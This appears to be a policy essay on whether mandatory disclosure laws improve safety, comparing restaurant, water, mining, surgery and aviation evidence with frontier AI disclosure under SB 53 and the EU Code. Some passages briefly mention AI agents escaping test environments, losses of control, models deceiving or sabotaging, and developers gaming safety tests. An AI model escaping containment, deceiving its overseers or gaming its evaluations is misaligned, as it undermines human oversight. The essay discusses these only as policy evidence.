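In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within two months, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades of A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

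Jin and Leslie tested several steps of the chain at once in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They matched inspection scores with confidential tax records for 13,544 restaurants and added hospital admissions from across California. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue hadn't depended on its hygiene score, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. The higher scores might have meant only that inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at illness, and found that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world, including New York City and South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades.

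Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, dispute the result on illness. While planning a randomised trial of grades in Seattle, they found that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. To see why the Los Angeles result was so clear, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and collected state records of salmonella cases going back to 1964.

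The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit the southern counties just before grading began, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. Cases in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the first grades went up. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis on the other southern counties as if they had all introduced grades in 1998, and found much the same apparent effect.

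In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that cases fell relative to central and northern California, but accept that the fall is not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles grades may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too, which is possible but can't explain why cases began to fall three years before the grades existed. The original study is therefore no longer good evidence that the grades reduced illness. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine its findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the grades may still have led customers to choose cleaner restaurants.

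*Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the grades to be dependable.

### Drinking water: fewer violations without customer pressure

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and any standards they violated. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports to customers, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. According to the Transparency Policy Project, severe health violations fell further, by 40% to 57%.

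One state's experience might be unusual, so Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) repeated the analysis with national data on more than 46,000 water suppliers in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* They matched suppliers that faced stricter disclosure rules with similar ones that only had to provide a report on request. Disclosure reduced health-related violations by about a third, and the effect lasted for at least four years. The method of disclosure made little clear difference.

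Customers probably did not cause the improvement. Almost every water supplier is a local monopoly, so unhappy households can't switch. The effect was also no larger where customers were richer or had different politics. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned about their own weaknesses by having to measure and report them, but they had no data on suppliers' internal processes to test this.

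This is encouraging for AI disclosure, because a developer that has to write a safety framework might discover a gap in its procedures even if nobody outside reads it. But the water reports compared each supplier with federal limits on contaminants, and a developer that writes its own limits is less likely to find that it has exceeded them.

The main weakness of the water studies is their data. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health-related violations to the federal database. *Sampling out* (Bennear et al.), a study of more than 500 Massachusetts suppliers, found that some also avoided violations by taking more samples than the law required. If the law allows bacteria in no more than 5% of a month's samples, a supplier with 3 bad samples out of 40 is over the limit, at 7.5%. If it takes another 25 samples and all are clean, the share falls to 4.6%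 and the violation disappears, though the water is no safer. A developer could do the same by rerunning a safety test until the average result fell below the threshold.

### Investors and consumers as readers

A study of American mines gives the best evidence that it matters who sees the information. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) could isolate the effect of showing them to investors by comparing mines whose owners were subject to the rule with mines whose owners were not.

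Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that the study covered 151 mine owners. Safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while the mines became less productive. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost 0.39% of its value on average when it disclosed that inspectors had found an imminent danger. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $3.9 million, almost four times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

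The comparison depends on the assumption that the two groups of mines would otherwise have changed in the same way. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, and large public companies may have reacted to it more strongly than private ones.

Data-breach laws rely on consumers instead of investors. People who know a company has lost their information can watch their accounts or freeze their credit. The embarrassment and cost should also make companies spend more on security. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) tested this with Federal Trade Commission data, using differences in when states adopted the laws. The laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1% between 2002 and 2009, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification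 Laws* (2016).

Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so a 6.1% fall in all identity theft would mean that the laws prevented at least a sixth of the thefts they could have influenced. But the estimate is fragile. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an earlier version of the research, covering 2002 to 2007, put the reduction at 2%, and iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes the researchers as finding no statistically significant effect. The data also depend on victims reporting the crime, so if breach notices make people more likely to report it, the laws could look less effective than they are.

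*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still considers the question far from settled. An average may also hide large differences between states. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, points out that the laws differ in whether companies must notify regulators as well as consumers, who can enforce the laws, and how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anyone.

### Improving the figures instead of the outcome

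In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart surgery to help patients choose better hospitals and surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients on Medicare in these states with those in other states. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. But surgeons and hospitals became more selective about whom they treated. Overall, care cost more and patients' health was worse, especially among the sickest.

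Publishing surgeons' death rates gives them a reason to turn away high-risk patients. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, of whom 90 have a 1% risk of dying and 10 have a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 2.9%. If the surgeon turns away five of the high-risk patients, it falls to 2.0% without any improvement in the surgery. Officials can adjust the published rates for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon who notices a risk factor missing from the official data can still lower their published rate by refusing to operate.

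Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run, and hospitals may have adapted later. AI developers face a similar temptation. A company that knows which test the public watches can train its model to do well on that test and neglect dangers the test doesn't cover.

The US Toxics Release Inventory raises a more basic doubt about whether disclosed figures are accurate. Factories report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the results. Reported releases fell by 30% between 2001 and 2010, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*. But factories don't have to measure what they release. The National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* explains that they may use engineering estimates, or subtract the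 amount of a chemical in their products from the amount they bought.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air pollution that factories reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with readings from EPA monitors. Companies reported large reductions, but the monitors did not always show matching declines. Reports can also overstate pollution. ProPublica investigated dangerous, cancer-causing emissions listed in the inventory for Portland and found that they weren't real.

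Even accurate figures would not prove that disclosure caused the decline. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, attributes the reductions mostly to higher productivity and better technology. It also says trends are hard to interpret because the EPA keeps changing which chemicals and businesses the inventory covers.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a Boeing 727 crashed into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Investigators found that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned only its own pilots, according to the National Academies' *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

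The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report dangerous situations voluntarily and confidentially. The FAA funds the system and gives people who report limited immunity from penalties, but the space agency NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could penalize them.

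By 2017 NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports, including 91,970 in 2016, and had issued over 6,350 alerts about particular hazards, or about one for every 230 reports. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that staff report voluntarily only if they expect a meaningful response, so a similar system for AI would have to show them that reporting achieves something.

It is hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented. American flying has become very safe, but NASA's *40 Years of Safer Aviation Through Reporting* describes the reports as one of 185 sources that the FAA and the industry use to find and reduce risks, and aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period. The alerts are more direct evidence that the system is useful, because each warned somebody about a specific hazard, though nobody can be sure an accident would otherwise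 have followed.

### Four conditions, applied to frontier AI

Disclosure seems to work best when people can compare the measures, someone who sees them can act, companies risk penalties for false reports, and the harm happens often enough to be counted. The studies support some of these conditions better than others. For example, none isolates the effect of penalties for false reports, although doubts about the reported toxic releases suggest why such penalties are needed.

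| Disclosure | Common measure | Who could act on it | Who produced the figures | How often the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Score out of 100 | Diners | County inspectors | About 1,700 confirmed salmonella cases a year in Los Angeles |
| Water reports | Federal contaminant limits | Mainly the suppliers' own staff | Suppliers | Violations every year |
| Mine-safety records | Citations and injuries | Investors | Inspectors and mine owners | Injuries every year |
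| Surgery report cards | Death rates | Patients and their doctors | Hospitals and state officials | Deaths every year |
| Frontier AI reports under SB 53 | None | Customers, investors, officials | Developers | No catastrophe so far |

Diners can compare two restaurants' scores because the same inspectors assign both. Two AI developers might each report a "low" risk that their models will help someone make a biological weapon, but use different tests and definitions of "low". Officials could require a common test, but the surgery report cards suggest that developers would then focus on the score rather than the risk itself. An outside body could reduce this problem by keeping the test questions secret and changing them regularly.

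A single score would also suit some customers better than others. Phillip Leslie himself warned against applying the restaurant result everywhere (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). One patient wants the cheapest health plan and another wants the best care, so a single grade would mean different things to them. Similarly, a hospital might want a model that never gives dangerous medical advice, while a security company needs one that can explain how hackers work.

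**Users who can act.** Diners who ignore a restaurant's C grade risk food poisoning themselves, but AI buyers often don't bear the harm from the models they choose. If a bank buys the cheaper of two equally capable coding models, and that model has weaker safeguards against cyberattacks, the bank keeps the saving while the victim of an attack by another of the model's users bears the damage. Even if the bank reads and understands both models' safety reports, it has little financial reason to pay more for the safer one. Hugging Face was in the victim's position in July 2026.

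Government inspectors produced the restaurant scores and mining citations, so companies had fewer opportunities to falsify them. Under SB 53, developers supply almost all the disclosed information, so the ban on false statements works only if someone can detect a false one. The EPA can put an air monitor outside a factory, but outsiders usually can't check a claim about an unreleased AI model unless the developer gives them access.

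The effect of disclosure is harder to measure when the harm is rare. Ho and colleagues had trouble detecting a 20% change in hospital admissions for food poisoning, of which California has about a thousand a year. Catastrophes caused by AI would be far rarer. Suppose the chance of one is 2% a year and a disclosure law halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 82% without the law (0.98^10) and 90% with it (0.99^10). A decade without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the law worked, even if it had halved the risk.

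Researchers could instead count less serious events, such as agents breaking out of a test environment. OpenAI alone reported more than 80 losses of control, so a large change in the true number could show up within a year or two. But better reporting can make the count rise while the danger falls. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, reports to that system grew from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year in its earlier decades, which does not mean that flying became ten times more dangerous. A useful count for AI would need a fixed definition, similar monitoring at each company, and the number of tasks the agents performed.

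### Readers with more power than the public

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider review mandatory disclosure in loans, medical consent, contracts and police procedure, and conclude that it mostly fails to inform people or improve their decisions. They blame the politics that produce the laws, the incentives of the companies that write the disclosures, and ordinary people's limited ability to use them. In a later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urge policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then look for a response that would help.

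This criticism applies well to a long system card that a company publishes for everyone. Most people who use a chatbot to write emails won't read hundreds of pages of test results, and would struggle to interpret them. But a reply in The Regulatory Review argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. The water reports are a good example, since violations fell even though customers probably had little to do with it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is mainly about disclosures meant to help consumers choose, but much of what AI developers must disclose is also useful to specialists.

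Regulators can act on disclosed data even if the public never reads it. American banks have to publish figures on their mortgage lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood, and Fung and colleagues describe how regulators may use these figures when deciding whether to approve a bank's merger. A bank with a poor lending record can therefore lose a merger even if no customers leave. For AI, this argument favours the EU's approach, because EU officials receive more information than California's and can act on it.

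Investors could reward developers for reducing risks, as they seem to have done with mines, but only risks that would cost the company money. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $500 billion in damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so even perfectly informed investors would care too little about the worst outcomes.

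Insurers are better placed to demand evidence because they can refuse to cover a developer that won't share its test results, and they can employ people who understand those results. However, insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. They would probably also cap or exclude losses large enough to bankrupt them, which would leave the most extreme risks uninsured.

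Rival developers may understand a disclosure best, because they run similar tests on similar models and can recognise a warning that a state official would miss. But companies are reluctant to help their competitors, and SB 53 doesn't require the state to share a confidential incident report with other developers. California could therefore receive a warning about a common weakness while other developers remained unaware of it, much as other airlines were unaware of the danger in the six weeks before the 1974 crash.

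## What AI companies have disclosed so far

Studies of restaurants and mines can only suggest how AI developers will respond to disclosure laws. Since 2023, researchers have also measured what AI developers publish. Most of these measurements track how much a company publishes, so it can score well without making its models safer.

### Stanford's transparency scores

The longest-running measure of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The California Report used its 2024 edition. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check 100 items about a company and its main model, and give one point for each item the company discloses in enough detail. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond, and their responses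 raised the average score by almost 10 points.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) attributed the 2024 rise in transparency partly to the index itself. Companies could submit previously unpublished information, and did so for about 17 items on average.

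The 17-point fall in 2025 overstates the decline in transparency, because only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same and several became stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying that its model generates text, but it must now list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. HAI, an AI institute at Stanford, also warns readers that the criteria changed. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers prepared.

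The set of companies changed too. Wan and colleagues give enough figures to compare both years for eight companies, whose average score fell by only about 6 points, from 53 to 47. Some companies' scores changed much more. IBM rose from 64 to 95, while Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

The clearest sign of a real decline in transparency is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had shared before. In 2024, AI21 Labs stated the size of its training data, OpenAI named its cloud provider, and Meta gave the number and type of chips it had used. In 2025, AI21 Labs and OpenAI did not disclose these details, and Meta gave only the type of chip.

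Companies are most secretive about the properties of their training data, for which they earned 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power. Only four of the 13 companies both tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model, so outsiders can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

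A high score is weak evidence that a company handles catastrophic risk well. IBM's 95 was for a small model that cost about $10 million to build, while the developers of the largest models disclosed the least about computing power. The three top scorers sell mainly to other businesses, which have a reason to ask questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products. Five large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

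### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they disclose. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies, and the institute averaged the grades. "Existential safety" in the table means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

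| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

Every company got a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make pausing conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting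 replacement.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow only its current framework, so once a company removes a promise to pause, California's attorney general can no longer enforce that promise under the law. A company could defend removing it by arguing that pausing alone would let a less careful rival take the lead, and that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one it would break.

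The grades are best read as informed opinion. Each expert could decide how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The institute relies mainly on what companies publish and can't verify it, which makes it hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. One of its 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so the grades partly reflect agreement with a policy. One of the seven experts founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53.

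Wan and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others (2025) that checked how 16 companies had followed through on voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they protected their model weights from theft. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies described such measures, some for the first time. The increase doesn't show that the weights became harder to steal, because the two groups of companies differ and a company may have described protections it already had.

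### Promises that change after publication

Developers often revise their safety frameworks, and readers may not notice what has been removed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, promise by promise. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

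silent revision rate = (changes not mentioned + changes mentioned only vaguely) ÷ all material changes

Companies clearly announced about 36% of material changes, vaguely mentioned 34% and left out 30%, so 64% were not clearly announced. A mention counts as vague if, for example, a company replaces a promise of outside testing "before every release" with one of testing "where appropriate" but announces only that it has "updated its approach to outside testing". Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a promise. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened promises, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

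These figures depend on many judgements about wording. A Claude model first classified the 710 entries, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of them individually. No other person classified the entries independently. Repeat runs mostly agreed, but they used the same model and could have repeated its mistakes. Claude is made by Anthropic, which has more framework versions in the study than any other company. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a promise in one respect and weakened it in another, which raises the 75% figure.

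Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of changes to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers can see every altered word. It has also published four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, between December 2025 and July 2026, and has withdrawn the first three from its website. It lists the changes it made to the framework, but readers can't check the list against the old texts.

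SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change, but the developer can give a general reason without identifying each promise that changed. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list the changes. A marked-up copy would be even easier to check, and Anthropic's practice suggests that producing one is not a serious burden.

### The first year of SB 53 and the Code of Practice

As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who could make decisions. For example, it couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

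Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 in December 2025, just before the law took effect. TensorFeed, a less established source, dates OpenAI's equivalent to May 2026. Even if that date is right, OpenAI may still have met the January deadline with its older Preparedness Framework, which was already public.

These publications are weak evidence that the law changed anything. CSIS finds that only modest state bills, which mirrored what the industry already did, became law. Most leading developers would probably have published some kind of framework in 2026 without SB 53. California's separate law on training data led to new documents, but they often contain little detail. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that Google posted one brief statement covering its generative AI in services from advertising to YouTube.

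Officials know little about compliance. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan called it "unclear" in August because the state lacked information, and she did not accuse any company of a violation. The state's first annual report, due in January 2027, will cover incidents but not the quality of frameworks.

Europe's record is harder still to judge from outside. Wan and colleagues list where the 13 companies in their index stood on the Code of Practice in late 2025:

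| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer |
| Signed in part | xAI |
| Had not signed | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney |

Signatories scored 11 points higher for transparency than other companies, but scoring was already under way when the Code appeared, and more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Mistral signed in full and still got the lowest overall grade in the index by the Future of Life Institute, which urged it to publish a full safety framework. Model Reports are confidential, so Mistral may have told the EU AI Office more than it has told the public, and outsiders can't count how many reports arrived late or incomplete. They can count only missing summaries of training data, since those are meant to be public.

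### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it can be to establish a breach even when the documents are public. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model rated "high" for a risk without first adding safeguards. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to reach that level for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). But in the model's system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and was treating it as if it had.

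According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. These safeguards mainly prevent people from misusing the model, whereas The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model itself.

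OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted to Fortune that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for long periods. OpenAI had included this explanation in the safety report it released with the model.

OpenAI stated in the system card that the precautionary rating activated the associated safeguards, so it can't easily argue that such a rating doesn't count. The argument therefore depends on whether the model has long-range autonomy. The same system card describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", which sounds close. But a model that works for hours on a programmer's task, with the programmer checking its progress, may still be unable to pursue a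 goal for days on its own. A clear definition in the framework, with a test and a score, would have settled the question.

The public evidence makes a claim of breach plausible but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's reading is possible, but it is also convenient for the company, which published it alongside the first model that benefited from it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they might not treat safety frameworks the same way, which would give developers another reason to write them vaguely.

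The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the rating, which shows one benefit of disclosure. The dispute is not evidence of harm, and no public information links GPT-5.3-Codex to the later attack on Hugging Face.

### Has disclosure changed what companies do?

None of these researchers tested whether companies became safer after a legal duty began. The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a crude comparison, because the institute published one edition a month before SB 53 took effect and the next one six months after. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the earlier edition, which covered eight of the nine companies.

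| Change in overall grade | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Meta | None |
| Stayed the same | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Alibaba Cloud |
| Fell | OpenAI, xAI | Z.ai, DeepSeek |

The American companies, which SB 53 affects most directly, did slightly better than the Chinese ones. A larger gap would be expected if the law had quickly made companies much safer, but eight companies are far too few to separate its effect from chance. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. xAI stopped answering the institute's survey, which may have lowered its grade without any change in its practices.

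Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework after the Code of Practice required signatories to consider it. Wan and colleagues treat this as evidence that the Code influenced what companies write. It probably did, but the addition reduces harm only if Google tests for manipulation and acts on the results.

The link between a published promise and a safeguard is closer for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's rating of the model led the company to add monitoring and divert risky requests to a weaker model. Publishing the promise gave outsiders a way to hold OpenAI to it, but the company might have taken the same steps under a private policy.

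The most forceful restriction on a release in 2026 came in June, when the US Commerce Department used export-control powers, not a transparency law, to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release. The Future of Life Institute attributes the order to national security concerns and does not connect it to any report required by SB 53. Disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led California officials to propose stronger rules, but that disclosure was voluntary.

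Researchers can probably best measure the effect of SB 53 at companies that did little before it, because the leading developers already published frameworks and test results. xAI, the most useful American case, now has a published framework, but by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found no procedure there that tied release decisions to crossing a danger threshold.

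## Evidence on disclosure and public trust

Governments also defend disclosure laws as a way to build public trust. In the announcement that he had signed SB 53, California Governor Newsom called it legislation "that builds public trust as this emerging technology rapidly evolves". The announcement contains no evidence for the claim, and there could hardly have been any, since the law took effect three months later. For the claim to be true, people would have to hear about what companies disclose, directly or through the news, and think better of the companies as a result.

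### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude towards a person or an organisation, whereas an organisation is trustworthy if it is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. Many people may distrust a careful developer or trust a careless one that has good publicity. In 2012, in *A Point of View*, O'Neill questioned whether "How can we restore trust?" was the right question, because more trust is an improvement only if those trusted deserve it.

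Transparency can fail to improve either trust or safety. O'Neill argues in *Trust and Transparency* that it certainly destroys secrecy but may not limit the deception and deliberate misinformation that damage trust. People may also write more guardedly when they know the public will read a document. A vague safety framework gives the public no better reason to trust the company. Publishing a framework also does not make a developer's staff better at containing their AI agents, although they may notice weaknesses while writing it, as American water suppliers apparently did.

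O'Neill is also wary of polls. Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill* quotes her as saying that people who say they don't trust hospital consultants still want their operations and are cross when they are delayed. Americans behave similarly with AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a poll released in March 2026, 51% used AI tools for research, up from 37% a year earlier. The share who trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time hardly changed, at 21%, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. For everyday errors, people's behaviour may be a better guide to their trust than their poll answers, since they can check a chatbot's work. But behaviour reveals little about trust in how companies handle catastrophic risk, because nobody can escape that risk by giving up chatbots.

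### What surveys have found

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey, covers over 48,000 people in 47 countries, questioned between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% believed that regulation was needed, according to The New Times. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* adds that 43% considered current regulations adequate. Because these figures concern the technology and its regulation, the study is a poor measure of trust in frontier developers. Someone may trust a chatbot to summarise an article without trusting its developer to keep it from helping a terrorist.

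American pollsters have asked about companies more directly. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the exact wording of its questions about confidence in companies and in the federal government. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) continues a yearly series on businesses that use AI. Two polls followed the incidents of summer 2026. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports a poll by Reuters and Ipsos, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

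| Poll and question | Sample and date | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 5,119 adults, 17–23 February 2026 | 59% not too much or none | 59% (August 2024) |
| Pew Research Center: confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI "effectively" | Same | 67% not too much or none | 62% (August 2024) |
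| Gallup: trust in businesses "to use artificial intelligence responsibly" | US adults, 2026 | 27% a lot or some | 31% (May 2025) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September 2026 | 73% worried | None |
| AP-NORC: which party would handle AI better | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | 39% neither | None |

Of these results, Pew's figure for companies is the closest to the Californian claim. It did not change, although SB 53 had been in force for about seven weeks by the second survey. This is weak evidence against the law, because few respondents can have read a safety framework by then and some had probably never heard of SB 53. Pew also asked about "U.S. companies" in general, which includes shops and banks as well as OpenAI.

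The average held steady, but Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in companies rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. The shifts were larger for the federal government, from 54% to 74% among Democrats and from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The change in control of the White House during that period is a likelier explanation than any disclosure law. A separate Pew survey in March 2025, cited by The Next Web (2026), had already found that Republicans trusted the country's ability to regulate AI more than Democrats did, six months before Newsom signed SB 53.

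In Gallup's longer-running series, trust in businesses rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, according to a web survey of 3,007 adults (Gallup, 2025), then slipped to 27% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026. Gallup held its 2024 and 2025 rounds in the spring, so the latest fall may predate the attack on Hugging Face in July. Most of the earlier rise came before any American state had a frontier disclosure law. Gallup's question covers all businesses, including a bank that uses AI to screen job applicants, so the answers may have more to do with hiring than with biological weapons.

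Without an earlier answer to the same question, nobody can tell whether the 73% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was a reaction to the summer's attacks. Answers to other questions changed very little. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, within the poll's margin of error of 3 points. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in late September, according to Labow, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too quickly. The two organisations worded their questions differently, but a sharp change in opinion over the summer would probably still have shown up.

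Polls offer less evidence about trust in those who would enforce disclosure laws, such as California's attorney general and the EU AI Office, because pollsters ask about the federal government. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a decline in confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, from 39% in 2023 to 36% in January 2026. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, a firsthand report on the same poll, describes opinion as largely consistent, and a change of 3 points supports that milder reading. Trust in the California and EU enforcers might be higher or lower than trust in the federal government.

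### Experiments on disclosure

An experiment could separate the effect of a law from everything else that happens in the same year, which surveys can't do. Researchers would describe the same frontier developer to several randomly chosen groups of people. They would tell one group that the developer publishes its test results, another that an outside auditor has checked them, and a third that the law requires both, then ask each group how far it trusts the company. The experiments below share parts of this design, but each differs from it in ways that limit what it can show about SB 53.

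In a Swiss study, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels certifying that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels raised people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, particularly where the stakes were high. This is encouraging for outside audits, but the respondents judged imagined uses of AI, not a company. The labels also report only passed audits, whereas an Illinois auditor may have to report that a developer broke its own framework. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review that covers the Swiss study, also describes interviews with American audit professionals, which suggested that the variety of auditing methods can itself reduce users' trust.

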